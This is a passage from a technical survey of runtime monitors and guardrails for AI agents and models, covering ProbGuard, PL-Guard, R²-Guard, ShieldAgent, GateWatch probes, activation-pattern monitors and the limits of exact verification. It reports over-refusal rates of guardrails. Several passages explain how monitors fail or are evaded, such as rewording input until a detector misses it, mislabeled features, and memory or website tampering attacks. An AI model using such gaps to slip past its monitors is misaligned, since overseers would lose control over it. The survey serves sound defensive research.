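For a household robot or an agent based on a language model, often nobody can specify the probability of each next step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities from recorded runs (traces). It describes each moment of a run by a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

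Suppose a tool-using agent reads sensitive data in 30 traces, then sends the data without approval in 3 of them and asks for approval in the other 27. ProbGuard adds one to each count, so that a possible transition never gets probability zero, and estimates the risk of a leak at 4/32, or 12.5%. If the monitor requires at least a 0.9 probability of avoiding a leak, it would intervene, because the estimated probability is only 87.5%. But 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%, and PRISM's calculation cannot narrow that range.

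Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent early prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt was a better compromise and did better than stopping at 0.5 on both safety and useful work. However, the warning can't enforce safe behavior because the agent may ignore it.

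In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but this required a threshold of 0.7, which also made the monitor raise an alarm on every safe run.

Each chain was learned from only 30 traces. For the household tasks, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one would have required between 530 and about 100,000 traces. Even that guarantee assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant about the past. If the agent behaves differently after an earlier failure that no predicate records, more traces will not correct the estimate. The traces also have to resemble later use, which they may not if an attacker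 plants instructions in the data that the agent reads. A reachability proof would still hold under such an attack because it doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses each action, provided the gateway enforces its rules and the model includes every action the agent can take.

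## Monitors that join exact rules to learned detectors

A gateway or shield depends on the facts it receives. A program can easily look up some facts, such as whether a person approved a tool call. But it usually takes a trained model to judge whether an email contains sensitive data, or whether a chatbot's reply explains how to commit a crime. Many recent monitors therefore have two parts. A neural network reads the text and assigns a probability to each predicate, such as "the data are sensitive". A written rule set then combines these probabilities into a verdict.

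This division lets an operator change a rule without retraining the network, and find out whether the network or the rule caused a wrong verdict. The step from probabilities to verdict can also be exact, but the probabilities are only estimates, and most of these monitors' weaknesses come from them.

### How ProbLog computes a probability from rules

ProbLog is a programming language for rules about uncertain facts. The probabilistic shields in the previous section use it too. A program lists basic facts with their probabilities, followed by rules that derive conclusions. The tool-call rule takes three:

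- A call is a leak if it goes to an external address and the data are sensitive.
- A call may pass if a person approved it.
- A call may pass if it is reversible and not a leak.

*Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) explains that ProbLog treats a conclusion as false unless some rule makes it true, so a call that no rule allows does not pass. ProbLog also treats the basic facts as independent, so the probability of a conclusion is a weighted count over the combinations of facts in which it holds. With the earlier probabilities (0.1 for approval, 0.8 for reversible, 0.3 for external and 0.2 for sensitive), the result is again 0.7768.

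ProbLog allows several rules for the same conclusion to apply at once, which some related languages forbid. It avoids counting any case twice by compiling to a deterministic circuit.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe the calculation in four steps, with an example in which a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.5):

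1. Keep only the rules and facts that matter for the question. If the question is whether Mary calls, the program drops a fact about whether John hears the alarm.
2. Rewrite the remaining rules as a Boolean formula, here "Mary hears the alarm ∧ (burglary ∨ earthquake)".
3. Compile the formula into an SDD.
4. Put the probabilities at the leaves and evaluate the circuit. The result is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14.

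The first version of ProbLog compiled to BDDs, and the 2013 version compiled to d-DNNFs. According to ProbLog's documentation, the current version uses SDDs by default and d-DNNFs if no SDD compiler is available.

DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. Manhaeve and colleagues use it to add handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6. The digits add up to 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. As with the probabilistic shields, gradients can pass through the circuit during training, so the network can learn to read digits from images labelled only with their sums.

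### PL-Guard

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to chatbots. The chatbot drafts a reply. For each predicate, such as "the reply gives step-by-step instructions", a language model reads the request and the draft and answers "True" or "False". PL-Guard uses the model's probabilities for those two words, rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the predicate gets 0.75.

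ProbLog then evaluates one group of rules for unsafe compliance, such as giving steps in reply to a request about cyber abuse, and another for over-refusal, such as refusing an educational request. If any rule in the first group has a probability above 0.5, PL-Guard instructs the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. If only rules in the second group do, it instructs the chatbot to answer helpfully.

Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. The same 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, wrote all the replies, and a different model scored them:

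| Method | Unsafe compliance (of 200) | Over-refusal (of 250) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 12 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) | 15 |
| Judge model that reviews the draft | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) | 30 |

Compared with the judge model, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies and refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the application. PL-Guard's one failure in 200 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.8%. With a simple text-matching scorer, the judge model's unsafe compliance rate was 38.5% instead of 6.0%, but PL-Guard was still rated safer.

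PL-Guard's improvement over the judge model may come mostly from asking narrower questions, and little from the logic. A policy with 4 predicates allowed 2.0% unsafe compliance, one with 16 allowed 0.5%, and one with 24 did no better. The logic is simple because each rule that decides the verdict joins just two predicates, so ProbLog only has to multiply two numbers. PL-Guard then uses only the strongest rule in each group. Chatterji and colleagues chose this because many weak rules can add up to a high total. For example, eight independent rules at 10% each would give a 57% probability that at least one applies. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the total probability of a violation, which is harder to compute without compilation.

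Separating the detector from the rules makes mistakes easier to trace. One harmful prompt asked how to obtain another person's official record. The detector assigned a probability of 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the reply gives harmful instructions". ProbLog multiplied these to get a 0.006 probability of unsafe compliance, so PL-Guard allowed the draft reply. The multiplication was correct, but the predicates did not cover other people's private records. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for this, although they think the reply, which directed the user to the responsible government office, was arguably safe.

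PL-Guard doesn't block anything itself. The chatbot receives the recommendation in a prompt and may ignore it, whereas a gateway can enforce its verdict.

### Rules that can be outweighed

An earlier system, *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), uses weighted rules instead of strict ones. It combines existing detectors for categories such as self-harm and violence with rules such as "if the text is about self-harm, it is unsafe". It scores every combination of true and false categories. The score is the product of the detectors' probabilities, multiplied by e^w for each rule of weight w that the combination satisfies. Breaking a rule therefore makes a combination less likely but not impossible.

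Suppose the detectors give "self-harm" 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.5, and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has a weight for which e^w = 4. The scores are:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Detectors | Rule satisfied? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 | Yes | 1.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| No | No | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |

The probability that the text is unsafe becomes (1.2 + 0.8) / 3.1, or about 0.65, up from 0.5.

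Across six benchmarks, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of safe and unsafe text. Taking the highest output from the same detectors, without rules, scored 0.816, so the rules helped. On harmful prompts disguised by several automated attacks, R²-Guard detected 98.7% on average, compared with 74.7% for the version without rules. That test contained no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the extra sensitivity would cause.

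The number of combinations doubles with each added category, so Kang and Li also built a faster version that groups related categories and processes one group at a time. With 20 categories in four groups of five, it processes 4 × 32 = 128 combinations instead of about a million. The faster version took 6% of the inference time and had the same average score, but it ignores some connections between groups. Exact compilation might have made this shortcut unnecessary, because a rule set made of simple implications often has low treewidth.

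*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extends the approach to agents that use websites. The language model GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, rewrites vague ones and merges duplicates. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses models and other tools to decide whether each predicate is true. A program then checks each rule. ShieldAgent reaches its verdict by comparing the weighted score if the action is taken with the score if it is not.

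Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on more than 3,000 recorded runs in which attacks had made an agent break a policy, along with safe runs. Its accuracy was 90.4% when the attack had tampered with the agent's memory and 91.7% when it had tampered with the website. The best competing method averaged about 83%. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the broken rules.

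It was less effective at guiding an agent during its work. Among runs that completed their task on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so almost half of the completed runs still broke a rule. Chen and colleagues weight the rules because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing every rule strictly would cause many false alarms. But with weights, the agent may take an action that breaks a correct rule if other rules outweigh it.

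### How detector errors pass through an exact rule

Strict rules have no such loophole, but they still depend on the detectors. Suppose a gateway enforces the tool-call rule and knows for certain whether a call is approved, reversible and external. A neural network decides whether the data are sensitive, and it misses one in five sensitive items. The gateway wrongly permits a call if the call is unapproved, reversible, external and sensitive, and the network misses it:

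0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00864

About 0.86% of all calls therefore get through wrongly, or 864 a day for an operator that handles 100,000 daily. This happens even though the gateway computes the rule exactly every time and a certificate for its circuit would pass every check.

The operator might not notice the errors from the overall share of calls permitted. If the network also labels 5% of harmless items as sensitive, the gateway wrongly blocks 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.864% of calls. These wrongly blocked calls offset the wrongly permitted ones in the total, so the gateway permits 77.68% of calls, the same as with a perfect detector.

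A compiled rule is still useful here because it shows which detector most needs to be accurate. The table gives the share of all calls that the gateway would wrongly permit if one detector made the same one-in-five error and the others were perfect:

| Error, in one case out of five | Calls wrongly permitted |
|---|---|
| Treats an unapproved call as approved | 4.46% |
| Treats an irreversible call as reversible | 3.38% |
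| Treats an external call as internal | 0.86% |
| Treats sensitive data as harmless | 0.86% |

False approvals do the most damage because approval overrides everything else. It would make sense to get approval from a signed record and use a neural network only for sensitivity.

These figures assume random errors, but an attacker can reword a document until the network misses it. If each version had an independent one-in-five chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of ten would get through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

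A second detector may help less than expected. Suppose two detectors each miss one in five sensitive items, and the gateway treats an item as sensitive when either flags it. If their misses are independent, adding the second detector would reduce wrongly permitted calls from 0.86% to 0.17%. If both miss the same items, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the rate would stay at 0.86%.

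### Facts that are not independent

Dependence also affects the calculation for a single call. Suppose a call is unapproved and reversible, and the network gives "external" and "sensitive" a probability of 0.5 each. ProbLog multiplies them and gets a leak probability of 0.25. With the same two outputs, the probability is 0.5 if the call must be either a customer export, which is both external and sensitive, or an internal newsletter, which is neither. It is 0 if exactly one of the two facts must be true.

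The rule author can fix this by adding a basic fact, "the call is a customer export", with probability 0.5, and deriving both properties from it. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) mentions hidden variables of this kind and Bayesian networks as ways to represent dependence. The circuit can handle the extra fact exactly, but someone has to know that the dependence exists.

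The independence assumption may also cause trouble when a network learns through the rules. Suppose the training data show that exactly one of two predicates is true, but not which. If the network gives them probabilities p and q, the circuit computes p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals 1 only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0. If the network expresses its uncertainty by giving each predicate 0.5, the result is only 0.5, so training pushes the network toward false certainty. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that common training methods have this bias toward overconfidence.

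In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) present evidence that networks settle on one valid answer because researchers apply the method improperly, not because of independence itself. The dispute matters for systems like DeepProbLog that train through the circuit. PL-Guard doesn't train this way, but it still multiplies the probabilities of events that may be dependent.

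### Calibration

Exact arithmetic on a network's probabilities is meaningful only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 have the property. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that PL-Guard's scores are not calibrated.

Neural networks can be very confident about inputs unlike their training data. In their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability above 0.95.

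A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, a probability of 0.8 for a yes-or-no predicate becomes 0.67. Scaling can't move a single predicate across a threshold of 0.5, but it can reverse the verdict of a rule that combines several. Two predicates at 0.8 multiply to 0.64, which is enough to trigger a PL-Guard rule, but after scaling they multiply to 0.44, which is too low. T therefore affects how strict the policy is, even though it doesn't appear in the rules.

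Calibration also depends on the inputs. If an operator chooses T using labeled examples from last month, the probabilities may be wrong again when users or attackers send different material.

### GateWatch

A monitor can also use a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but the individual numbers rarely correspond to recognizable concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a long list of features (learned directions in the activations), only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a description, such as "mentions of free offers".

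Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, build probes that consist of a few logic gates over such features. One method, called Compile, starts from a classifier that works like a single neuron of the kind discussed in the section on trained classifiers, with the features as yes-or-no inputs. Only some of the steps preserve its behavior:

| Step | Exact? |
|---|---|
| Turn each feature into a bit: active or not | No, the strength of the feature is lost |
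| Keep only the most informative bits | No |
| Round the classifier's weights to whole numbers | No, some decisions may change |
| Convert the rounded classifier into logic gates | Yes |
| Remove gates until the circuit is small enough | No, but the program removes those that matter least on held-out examples |
| Store the finished circuit as a lookup table | Yes |

The exact conversion uses software from chip design. Before pruning, circuits built from features at one layer averaged 6,157 gates. Pruning left each with at most five, so the final rule may behave quite differently from the original classifier.

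Two other methods build small circuits directly. Search tries out many Boolean expressions, and Train adjusts a network of gates by gradient descent. Spanioli and David tested all three on 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google:

| Probe | Average accuracy | Features used |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | 83.84% | None |
| Full sparse-autoencoder probe | 81.66% | 16,384 |
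| GateWatch, Search | 80.49% | 3.8 on average |
| GateWatch, Compile | 78.48% | At most a few |
| GateWatch, Train | 78.42% | At most a few |

The Search circuits had 3.5 gates on average and came within 1.17 percentage points of the full probe. The comparison favors the circuits, because they could use features from all 42 layers and every token (word or part of a word), while the full probe used one layer and the last token. With the same restriction, the Search circuits reached only 74.02%.

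The gates themselves seem to reduce accuracy very little. When Spanioli and David trained more flexible classifiers on the features that Search had selected, accuracy stayed between 80.39% and 80.61%. The choice of features matters more. In a task about sad tweets, when only eight bits were kept, 95% of the examples had the same bits as an example with the opposite label, so no rule using only those bits could tell them apart. Small circuits did well on tasks that depend on which concepts occur in a text, such as spam detection, where they beat the full probe by 2.57 points, but they trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks about how statements relate to each other.

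A circuit with four inputs has only 16 possible input settings, so an auditor can read the complete rule without any of the compilation methods described earlier. Running 1,000 probes at once slowed the language model by only 2% to 3%.

But the auditor relies on the features' labels to understand the rule. A language model usually writes these labels from examples that activate the feature, and Spanioli and David warn that some are vague or wrong. Suppose a rule raises an alarm when "requests for passwords" is active and "security training" is not. If the second feature responds to any formal business language, a formally worded phishing email would not raise the alarm. The auditor could prove that the rule never raises an alarm when "security training" is active and still misunderstand what the rule does. To check a label, the auditor has to test the feature on new text, including text chosen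 to make it fail. GateWatch's accuracy figures also come from fixed datasets, not from agents at work.

### Storing activation patterns in a BDD

An older kind of monitor needs no labels, because it only checks whether a network's activity resembles its activity on the training data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, developed it for image classifiers in cars. After training, they run the training images through the network again and record which neurons in a late layer are on for each correctly classified image. A BDD for each class stores these patterns. In use, if the network classifies an image as a stop sign but its pattern is not in the stop-sign BDD, the monitor raises an alarm. The check takes at most one step per neuron.

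The monitor also accepts patterns that differ in a few neurons from those already seen, because storing only the seen patterns would cause too many alarms. A program can add these by letting one variable at a time take either value. For the pattern 001, this gives "any, 0, 1", "0, any, 1" and "0, 0, any", which together contain 001 and the three patterns that differ from it in one place. With 40 neurons, allowing up to two differences adds 820 patterns for each one seen, but the BDD doesn't have to list them separately.

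The results for a network that reads handwritten digits show the trade-off. The network misclassified 1.19% of the test images, from which the last column follows:

| Differences allowed | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With two differences allowed, the monitor rarely raised an alarm but missed five out of six errors. On stop signs, with three differences allowed, it raised an alarm on 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those alarms were for real errors.

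An alarm means that no correctly classified training image of that class had a similar pattern. The monitor can still raise an alarm on a correct classification or miss a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues say the BDDs are practical up to around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the decision. They also did this in the stop-sign test, where they monitored 21 of 84 neurons.

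Small changes in lighting can also cause false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculates how far each neuron's value could move if the input changed by up to a chosen amount. If a neuron could switch on or off within that range, the BDD accepts it as either on or off. This guarantees that no input within the chosen amount of a training image raises an alarm. On an indoor test track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, which is still roughly one every 80 seconds for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. The monitor detected unusual conditions, such as darkness or ice, about as often as before. The method can also use two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values, but this doubles the number of BDD variables.

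Later monitors don't always need a BDD. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a 2023 system that stores the patterns as plain arrays and uses graphics processors to compare a new pattern with all of them at once. Another type records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training data. These ranges form a box, and a verifier can try to prove that no combination of values inside the box leads to a dangerous output. The verifier then doesn't have to analyze the earlier layers or the huge space of possible images, while the monitor checks during operation that the values stay inside the box. The proof does not cover inputs that produce values outside the box, so the car needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down, whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

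## Where exact compilation stops, and what is used beyond it

Exact compilation can fail for four reasons. The function may have no small compiled form, the question may be hard for that kind of model, the system may be too large, or the requirement may be one that no algorithm can decide. A faster computer or a better variable order helps with only some of these.

### Short rules with no small compiled form

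Suppose an operator can grant an agent any of 1,000 permissions, but certain pairs must never be granted together, such as creating a payment and approving it. Let xᵢ mean that the operator withholds permission i. Each forbidden pair gives a clause xᵢ ∨ xⱼ. If every permission conflicts with three others, the rule has only 1,500 clauses, and withholding every permission satisfies it.

Whether this rule compiles depends on the pattern of conflicts, which can be drawn as a graph with a point for each permission and a line for each forbidden pair. If conflicts stay within small departments, the graph splits into pieces that share no variables, and compilation is easy. The hard case is an expander, a graph where each point has few lines but dividing the points into any two large groups cuts many lines. The 2014 paper on separating DNNFs from CNF formulas proved that rules built on expanders need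 DNNFs whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. BDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs can't be small for these rules either, because each can be converted into a DNNF with little added size.

The proof uses rectangles, like the proof about negating structured d-DNNFs:

1. A DNNF with s gates covers the satisfying assignments with at most about s rectangles. Each rectangle may divide the variables differently, but both groups are always large.
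2. In an expander, that division cuts many lines. Take one that joins xᵢ on the left to xⱼ on the right. If the rectangle allowed xᵢ to be false on the left and xⱼ to be false on the right, it would also contain the combination of the two, which breaks the clause. So one of the two variables is true throughout the rectangle.
3. Each rectangle therefore fixes many variables to true, which leaves it with few assignments. When xᵢ is false, its three neighbors must all be true, which is one possibility. When xᵢ is true, the neighbors have at most eight. Fixing xᵢ to true therefore keeps at most 8/9 of the satisfying assignments, and the factors multiply for variables that no line joins.

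If the graph is large enough for each rectangle to fix 1,000 such variables, a rectangle covers less than one in 10⁵¹ of the satisfying assignments, so the circuit needs more than 10⁵¹ gates. This bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and it applies to any compiler that outputs DNNFs.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

In 2020 Pablo Barceló and three co-authors proposed measuring how interpretable a kind of model is by how fast a program can compute explanations for its decisions. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, apply this measure to models that vote:

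| Question | One decision tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts fix the decision? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most d facts reverse it? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some d or fewer facts fix it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
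| What share of inputs with these facts get the same decision? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?", one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. The third row covers finding a sufficient reason of limited size, which is harder than finding one from which no fact can be dropped. Barceló and colleagues had already placed neural networks in the same classes as the voting models.

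The questions stay hard even when every voter has constant size. Having fewer voters makes the questions easier, but only if the voters are trees. To explain a decision by three trees with 100 leaves each, a program can go through all 100³ = 1 million combinations of leaves and discard the contradictory ones. With 100 such trees there are 10²⁰⁰ combinations, too many to go through.

Combining two linear models is enough to make the questions hard. Suppose one model accepts when a weighted sum is at least T, the other accepts when the same sum is at most T, and the pair accepts only when both do. The pair then accepts at least one input if and only if some subset of the weights adds up to T. This is the subset-sum problem again, so this particular construction shows hardness only when the weights have many digits.

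A related problem in mechanistic interpretability is finding a "circuit", a small subnetwork that accounts for some behavior of a network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of this search are intractable, including several that accept an approximate answer. They also found that a weaker goal is easy to reach, which is to find a subnetwork that reproduces the behavior and has at least one part whose removal would break it.

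### The arithmetic of a language model

Language models are far from anything that compiles, as a rough estimate shows. A hypothetical model might have 4,096 values per layer, with each value rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255 and each weight to one from −127 to 127. One neuron's running sum could then take about 133 million values. The neuron has 32,768 input bits, so its size limit, calculated as in the section on trained classifiers, is about 4.3 trillion nodes, or about 70 terabytes at 16 bytes per node.

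That is an upper limit for a single neuron, so the true diagram could be smaller. There is no useful upper limit for the whole network. Each layer passes 32,768 bits to the next, which allows about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ patterns, and no known structure would let a compiler merge nearly all of them. Attention layers, which let each part of a text draw on the others, also multiply computed values by each other, and a BDD for the product of two variables grows too large under any variable order. Compilation has already run out of time or memory on binarized networks with a few dozen hidden neurons.

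### Requirements that no algorithm can decide

Some requirements can't be checked exactly with any amount of memory. Suppose a policy forbids a language model from writing any program that would delete a customer database when run. Adding a delete command to the end of a program that can't touch the database produces a program that breaks the policy exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can apply this policy correctly to every program.

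*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) turns this into a general statement about filters on a model's output. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Such an algorithm could itself serve as the filter. Conversely, given an exact filter, a program can classify any text by searching through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that text, then checking whether the filter blocks it.

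For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, an engineer could add them as a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would decide the policy exactly. A filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem doesn't show how often these mistakes occur in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that a filter can still be accurate enough to be useful. It also doesn't apply to outputs of limited length, because any finite set of texts is decidable, in principle, by looking them up in a table. For outputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows, so the exception has little practical value.

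A more useful exception is a monitor that intercepts every action of a running program and can block it before it happens. Such a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a given set of actions. It doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever reach a delete command, because it can block the command when the program tries to run it. This is a strong argument for enforcing rules at a gateway, where tool calls arrive one at a time, as well as on the text the model writes. If a policy depends on what a text means or causes, Amer and colleagues recommend writing it as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker.

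### What a hardness theorem leaves open

NP-hardness concerns a whole family of problems. An auditor has just one member to deal with, and it may be easy. The expander result is more specific, because it picks out particular functions, but an operator can draw the conflict graph of an actual policy and see whether it looks like an expander. The auditor needs some structure that a program can use:

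| Structure | What it makes feasible |
|---|---|
| Groups of rules that share few variables (low treewidth) | Compiling the whole rule set |
| A neuron with small whole-number weights | Compiling the neuron |
| A vote among only a few trees | Several kinds of explanation |
| A score that adds one term per feature, with few values per feature | Sufficient reasons, including the smallest |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions, checked as they happen | Exact enforcement |

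The additive case shows how much such details matter. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a high income, 2 for a medium one and 0 for a low one. It adds 3 points for no debts or 1 for some, and subtracts 2 for many. The lender accepts applicants with at least 4 points. A high income doesn't guarantee acceptance, because an applicant with a high income and many debts scores only 4 − 2 = 2. A program can find this by assuming the lowest score for debts. It doesn't need to check combinations of features, because each feature contributes to the total separately.

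Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that this remains easy as long as each feature has a small, fixed number of possible values. If features are continuous and a neural network computes each term, finding the worst case for even one term is hard. Counting the accepted inputs is #P-complete even with few values per feature but, as with single neurons, becomes feasible when the weights have few digits.

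Compilation can fail because the rule has no small compiled form or because the compiler branched on the wrong variables, and the failure itself is only weak evidence of which. Language models don't obviously have any of the properties that keep a compiled form small, since each layer mixes nearly all of its values together.

### What other methods guarantee

Several methods go further than compilation by answering fewer questions or by changing the system:

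| Method | Guarantee | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compilation | Counts and other queries over all inputs | Networks with a few dozen neurons |
| Network verifier | No violation in a stated region, or a counterexample | Mostly thousands to millions of parameters |
| Provable circuit discovery | A subnetwork stays close to the full network in a stated region | Small image networks |
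| Network trained as a Boolean circuit | Every unit is a logic gate | Truth tables |
| Machine-written software proof | The code has a stated property whenever it runs | 123 software libraries |

### Verifiers based on bounds

Most leading network verifiers calculate limits on what each neuron can output, given limits on the inputs. Consider a tiny network with inputs x and y between 0 and 1, and the output

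max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each term lies between 0 and 1 and the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove a requirement that the output never exceeds 1.5, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. When x is at least y, the second term is 0 and the output is at most 1. When y is at least x, the first term is 0 and the output is again at most 1, so the requirement is proved. Real verifiers use tighter bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs, and may need thousands of splits. Some also learn from dead ends, as satisfiability solvers do.

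These tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved and had no recorded wrong answers.

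Almost a third of the problems behind the 94% figure concern one sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and a deliberately simple entrant solved 46% of the total. The largest network has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 problems. A typical problem is to determine whether small changes to one image can alter its label, so a proof applies only to that image. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 such questions within 1,000 seconds each when tested on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust.

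The answers are also less certain than a certified count. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation, and the organizers name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Floating-point rounding also affects results, so the 2026 rules put counterexamples that miss the output requirement by up to 0.0001 in a separate category. These earn points but can't overturn another tool's proof.

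### Subnetworks with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to find subnetworks that provably behave like the whole network. Their program goes through the network's parts one at a time and tries replacing each part's output with a constant. To check a replacement, it uses the verifier to determine whether the reduced and original networks, given the same input, can ever produce outputs that differ by more than a set tolerance. If they can't, the program leaves the part out of the subnetwork. This is the same greedy method that finds sufficient reasons, applied to parts of a network instead of facts.

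The usual method tests each removal on sample inputs only. Hadad and colleagues checked how often its subnetworks stayed within the tolerance over the whole region around those inputs:

| Task | Sampling: time | Sampling: within tolerance | Proof: time | Proof: within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 612 seconds | 100% |
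| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 991 seconds | 100% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 180 seconds | 100% |

The proved subnetworks were only slightly larger. On digits, for example, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. So at least on these tasks, most subnetworks found by sampling were unreliable very close to the inputs used to find them, and fixing this mainly required more computing time rather than much larger subnetworks.

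A greedy search can still keep unnecessary parts. Suppose three parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network outputs their exclusive OR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the first part alone is enough. But removing any single part changes the output, so a search that tries removing one part at a time keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful subnetwork never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which that holds. A person still has to interpret the subnetwork, because the proofs establish only what it outputs.

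### Networks made of logic gates

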